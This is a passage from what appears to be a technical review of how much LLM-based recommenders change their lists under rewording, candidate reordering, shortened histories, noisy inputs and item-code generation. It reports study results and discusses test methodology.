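| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

The profile sentence changed the lists more than rewording did in all six settings, and moved them towards items that are unusually popular with the stated group. Gan and Dong isolate this effect by subtracting the drift from rewording, which leaves between 0.03 and 0.08. The profile prompts contain a sentence that the reworded ones lack, so a closer control would be to add a sentence with no useful information.

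The low similarities after rewording (0.39 to 0.55) may not be due to rewording alone, because they also reflect any variation between runs of the same prompt. That variation was large in the study of AI shopping advice described earlier.

Training a language model on recommendation prompts doesn't necessarily make it robust to changes in the prompt. *Do LLMs Benefit from User and Item Embeddings in Recommendation Tasks?* (2026) reports that Llama models using only text did poorly with prompt templates they hadn't seen in training. The paper's own model, which also receives numerical summaries of users and items, still performed well with unseen templates.

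### The order of the candidates

For a re-ranker, the order of the candidates in the prompt is a fourth source of change. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) tested three open-weight models on the same 25 candidates in 20 random orders. It computed each ranking from the models' probabilities for the candidate labels, so the same prompt always gave the same ranking and only the order of the candidates could cause a difference. The average Kendall's tau between rankings was 0.58 to 0.70. A tau of 0.64 means that two rankings order about 54 of the 300 pairs of candidates differently.

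They also tested three remedies. These are the results for Llama 3.2 3B on film data:

| Method | Right item in top 5 | Kendall's tau | Model runs per list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ranking | 55.6% | 0.64 | 1 |
| Combine three shuffled rankings | 54.8% | 0.75 | 3 |
| Pick the best item, remove it, reshuffle and repeat | 56.3% | 0.83 | 25 |
| Correct for the model's position bias | 59.2% | 0.12 | up to 10 |

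The bias correction gave the best accuracy but by far the least consistent rankings. A likely reason for the inconsistency is that it learns only from the top item in each run, which leaves the order of the others poorly determined. Overlap@5 would show how much of this inconsistency affects a user who sees five items. Picking one item at a time is the most consistent method, but it needs 25 runs. This method builds on *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Bito, Ren and He, 2025).

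The favoured position differs between models. Llama 3.2 3B put later candidates in its top five more often. In *Reasoning to Rank* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 ranked the right item higher when it came first in the prompt. In *Ranked by Position* (2026), the best positions were early but not first, and moving an irrelevant film through the prompt shifted its average rank by up to 3.09 places. The shift was only 0.06 for a re-ranker built to ignore order. Testers should therefore use several random orders instead of assuming a particular bias. They should also shuffle the labels, since *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a preference for a position from a preference for a label such as "A".

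When testing a history edit, the tester should use the same candidate order before and after the edit. The tester should then repeat the comparison with other orders, because of the copying problem described earlier. In the uncertainty study, Qwen3-8B copied the original order in 48.9% of cases, while Llama 3.1 8B more often reversed it (39.0%) than copied it (7.1%).

### Shorter histories and missing item text

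The main part of *Towards Realistic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Recommender Systems*, from November 2026, tests whether a model's uncertainty can indicate a bad ranking. The researchers took 1,000 cases from each of four datasets and had Llama rank 20 candidates, one of which was the right item. They then cut each interaction history to the latest one, three, five or ten interactions. Separately, they removed one field, such as the title or category, from all the candidate descriptions.

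This table shows how often the right item made the top ten. A random ranking would score 50%.

| Dataset | Everything included | Histories shortened | One field removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 54.6% | 55.7% | 53.9% |
| Books | 69.7% | 76.8% | 71.7% |
| Films | 57.9% | 59.4% | 61.4% |
| Local businesses | 60.5% | 64.9% | 61.4% |

Accuracy mostly rose when the model had less information, partly because shorter prompts led to less copying. Cutting the book histories to one interaction reduced the share of copied or reversed rankings from 29.6% to 7.1%. The averages for shortened histories also include the full ones, so they slightly understate the gains from shortening. Part of the apparent gain for films arose because the cases that had a title or description to remove were easier to begin with.

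The researchers compared eight measures of uncertainty. They scored each by the probability that it is higher for a ranking that misses the right item than for one that includes it, so 0.5 is chance. For the measure that did best on Llama, they asked the model separately for its single best candidate and added up the probability it gave to items outside the top ten it had already produced. This measure scored similarly on Llama with full information (0.628), shortened histories (0.634) and missing text (0.640), but on Qwen it scored 0.447, worse than chance.

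They also checked whether the edit that changed a list more, the shortened history or the missing text, was the one that did more damage. When improvements counted as zero damage, the edit with the larger RBO distance was more harmful in 74.6% of the 1,819 cases without a tie. Always guessing the more common answer would have been right in 50.2%. But when improvements counted as negative damage, which left 3,617 cases, the RBO rule was right in only 49.7%, compared with 57.5% for guessing the more common answer. Large movements in a list went with large changes in accuracy, in either direction.

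### Explanations from noisy histories

Some services also use a language model to explain their recommendations. Zhang and colleagues tested such explanations in *RobustExplain*, published in January 2026, by keeping the recommended product fixed and editing the user's history. They added random items, shuffled the order, added items from categories the user rarely chose, replaced items with ones from other categories, and deleted details such as ratings and dates. Each type of edit had five levels of severity, so 20 simulated users gave 500 pairs of explanations for each of four models.

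Average scores were almost the same for every type of edit, between 0.506 and 0.512, and the paper's text and tables differ on which type is hardest. The components of the score varied much more, with averages of 0.71 for similarity in length, 0.60 for shared words, 0.48 for shared keywords and 0.38 for shared phrases. The length component reveals little about content, because two unrelated explanations of equal length would get full marks for it.

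The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.532, while the two smallest scored 0.492. Without repeated runs of the unedited prompt, we can't tell whether the larger model is less sensitive to noise in the history or its wording just varies less from run to run.

### Models that generate item codes

Generating item codes adds another way for a small input change to have a large effect. These models usually use beam search, which builds codes one token at a time and keeps only the most likely partial codes. When the search drops a partial code, the model can no longer recommend any item whose code starts with it.

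Suppose the first token has three possible values with probabilities of 0.40, 0.31 and 0.29, each shared by five products. To keep the example simple, the search keeps the two most likely values and returns all ten of their products. A kettle accounts for 90% of the third value's probability, or 0.26 overall. If the other two values' probabilities are split evenly among their products, the kettle is the most likely product in the shop, but the search leaves it out. An edit to the history then swaps the probabilities of the second and third values. Each changes by only 0.02, but the swap replaces half the list and puts the kettle first.

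Such losses are common. In *Understanding Semantic IDs*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) traced the items users actually chose next through the search in TIGER, a recommender that represents items as codes. Of the items that were plausible recommendations before the search began, only 29.9% were still available after the last content-based token.

They also reordered the fields of item descriptions without changing a word. The text encoder still recognized the item 99.57% of the time, but on average 38.4% of items received a different code. The share ranged from 14.0% to 73.5%, depending on the dataset and the method of making codes.

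A tester who rewords a description therefore has to decide what happens to the code:

- If the old code stays, the edit can't affect a model that sees only codes.
- If the item gets a new code without retraining, the model has never learned to connect that code with the item.
- If the model also trains again, the test needs a seed baseline.

In every case, the comparison should use items, because the same product may have a different code in each list.

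Codes based on user behaviour may change even if nobody edits a description. *A Unified Language Model for Large Scale Search, Recommendation, and Reasoning* (2026) looked at the 50 nearest neighbours of each of a million music artists in the data behind such codes. After three weeks, the typical artist had kept about 37 of them. The paper warns that such codes may need frequent retraining.

*When History Misleads* shows that measuring how an edit changes an item-code model's probabilities for each code is no substitute for generating a new list. For requests where the right item had missed the top ten, the researchers deleted the past interaction whose removal raised that item's score the most. The item entered the top ten in only 1.1% of cases with Llama and 1.5% with Gemma. In 12% and 17% of cases, respectively, a competing item near the cutoff gained even more.

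### Comparisons with conventional recommenders

Most direct comparisons of language models with conventional recommenders measure accuracy. Studies that make the same edits to users' histories for both and compare the resulting lists are hard to find. *The Recall Ceiling of LLM Recommendation Reranking* (2026) comes closest. In it, five language models re-ranked candidates from a conventional SVD recommender for 500 MovieLens users. The models barely changed SVD's ranking, with a Kendall's tau of 0.957 to 0.999 between the original and new orders, and all five were less accurate than the original.

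When SVD selects the candidates and a language model recommends from among them, the system's stability probably depends mostly on SVD. In the live service, a change to the user's history could also change the candidates. A tester who edits the history only in the language model's prompt would miss this effect, so both stages need to run again after the edit.

For a fair comparison, both systems should receive the same users, candidates and edits. Suppose a conventional recommender always returns the same list for the same history, and keeps 8.5 of Ana's ten films on average after an edit. The language model in the earlier example kept 6.6. The edit's own effect is 0.15 for both systems, and sampling causes the rest of the language model's change. Ana notices the total change, while the edit's own effect shows how strongly each system depends on one interaction.

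### Which list measures carry over

| Measure | Re-ranker with fixed candidates | Free titles or generated codes |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap@k, FRBO@k | Unchanged | Match items first, and report empty places |
| Jaccard similarity | Unchanged | Lists may differ in length, so it no longer determines overlap |
| Kendall's tau | Unchanged for complete rankings | Use the top-k version |
| TopOut | Unchanged | Unchanged after matching |
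| Baseline | Repeat the prompt and shuffle the candidates | Repeat the prompt |

Jaccard similarity and overlap@10 can give different scores for identical lists when invented items have been removed. If two lists of ten films each lose two invented films and keep the same eight real ones, their Jaccard similarity is 1, but their overlap@10 is 0.8 because it still divides by ten. Reporting the average number of valid items per list helps readers understand the difference.

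For a re-ranker choosing 10 of 20 candidates, two random lists share five items on average, so an overlap of 0.6 is barely better than chance. When a model writes titles freely, chance overlap can't be calculated this way because there is no fixed catalogue size, and the model may suggest the same famous films to everyone. The overlap between different users' lists is a more useful baseline.

When a chatbot answers in prose, the tester must also decide which products count as recommended. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) ran 50 shopping prompts 30 times each within a day on four configurations of commercial models. The model's final recommendations were more consistent across repeated answers than the full set of products it mentioned.
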